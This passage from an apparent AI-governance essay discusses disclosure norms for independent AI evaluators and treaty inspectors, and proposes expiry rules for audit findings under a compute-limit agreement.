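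People who do this work disagree about how much evaluators should publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company would give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that outsiders can judge the evaluators too. Otherwise, she argues, a company could more easily get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

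Her concern applies to treaty inspectors, but rival states would have more than commercial secrets to protect. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary and giving the full report to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. This arrangement is hard to copy in a treaty when the governments entitled to the full report include the inspected state's main rival.

As a workable minimum, inspectors might publish what access they had, which dates they covered, what they could not check, and whether their conclusion depended on evidence they had to withhold. METR published much of this in November, and Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that they had relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Neither disclosure revealed the secrets.

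Findings would also need an expiry rule. The IAEA's conclusions cover a past year and never formally lapse, although they become less reassuring over time. Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit finding list the conditions it depends on, such as the version of a model, and expire when those conditions change.

Under a compute limit, the parties could set a finding's expiry date according to how long a violation would take. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could exceed a limit of 10^25 operations in 29 days, so a two-month-old finding would offer little assurance that a party was still complying. A hidden site ten times as large would need 290 days to exceed a limit of 10^27, so a finding could reasonably remain valid for several months. The parties would have to shorten these periods as chips became faster or if they lowered the limit.

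When a finding expires, it should be replaced with "no conclusion" and the reason should be stated. Otherwise a state could be presumed to be in breach just because an inspector's flight was cancelled.
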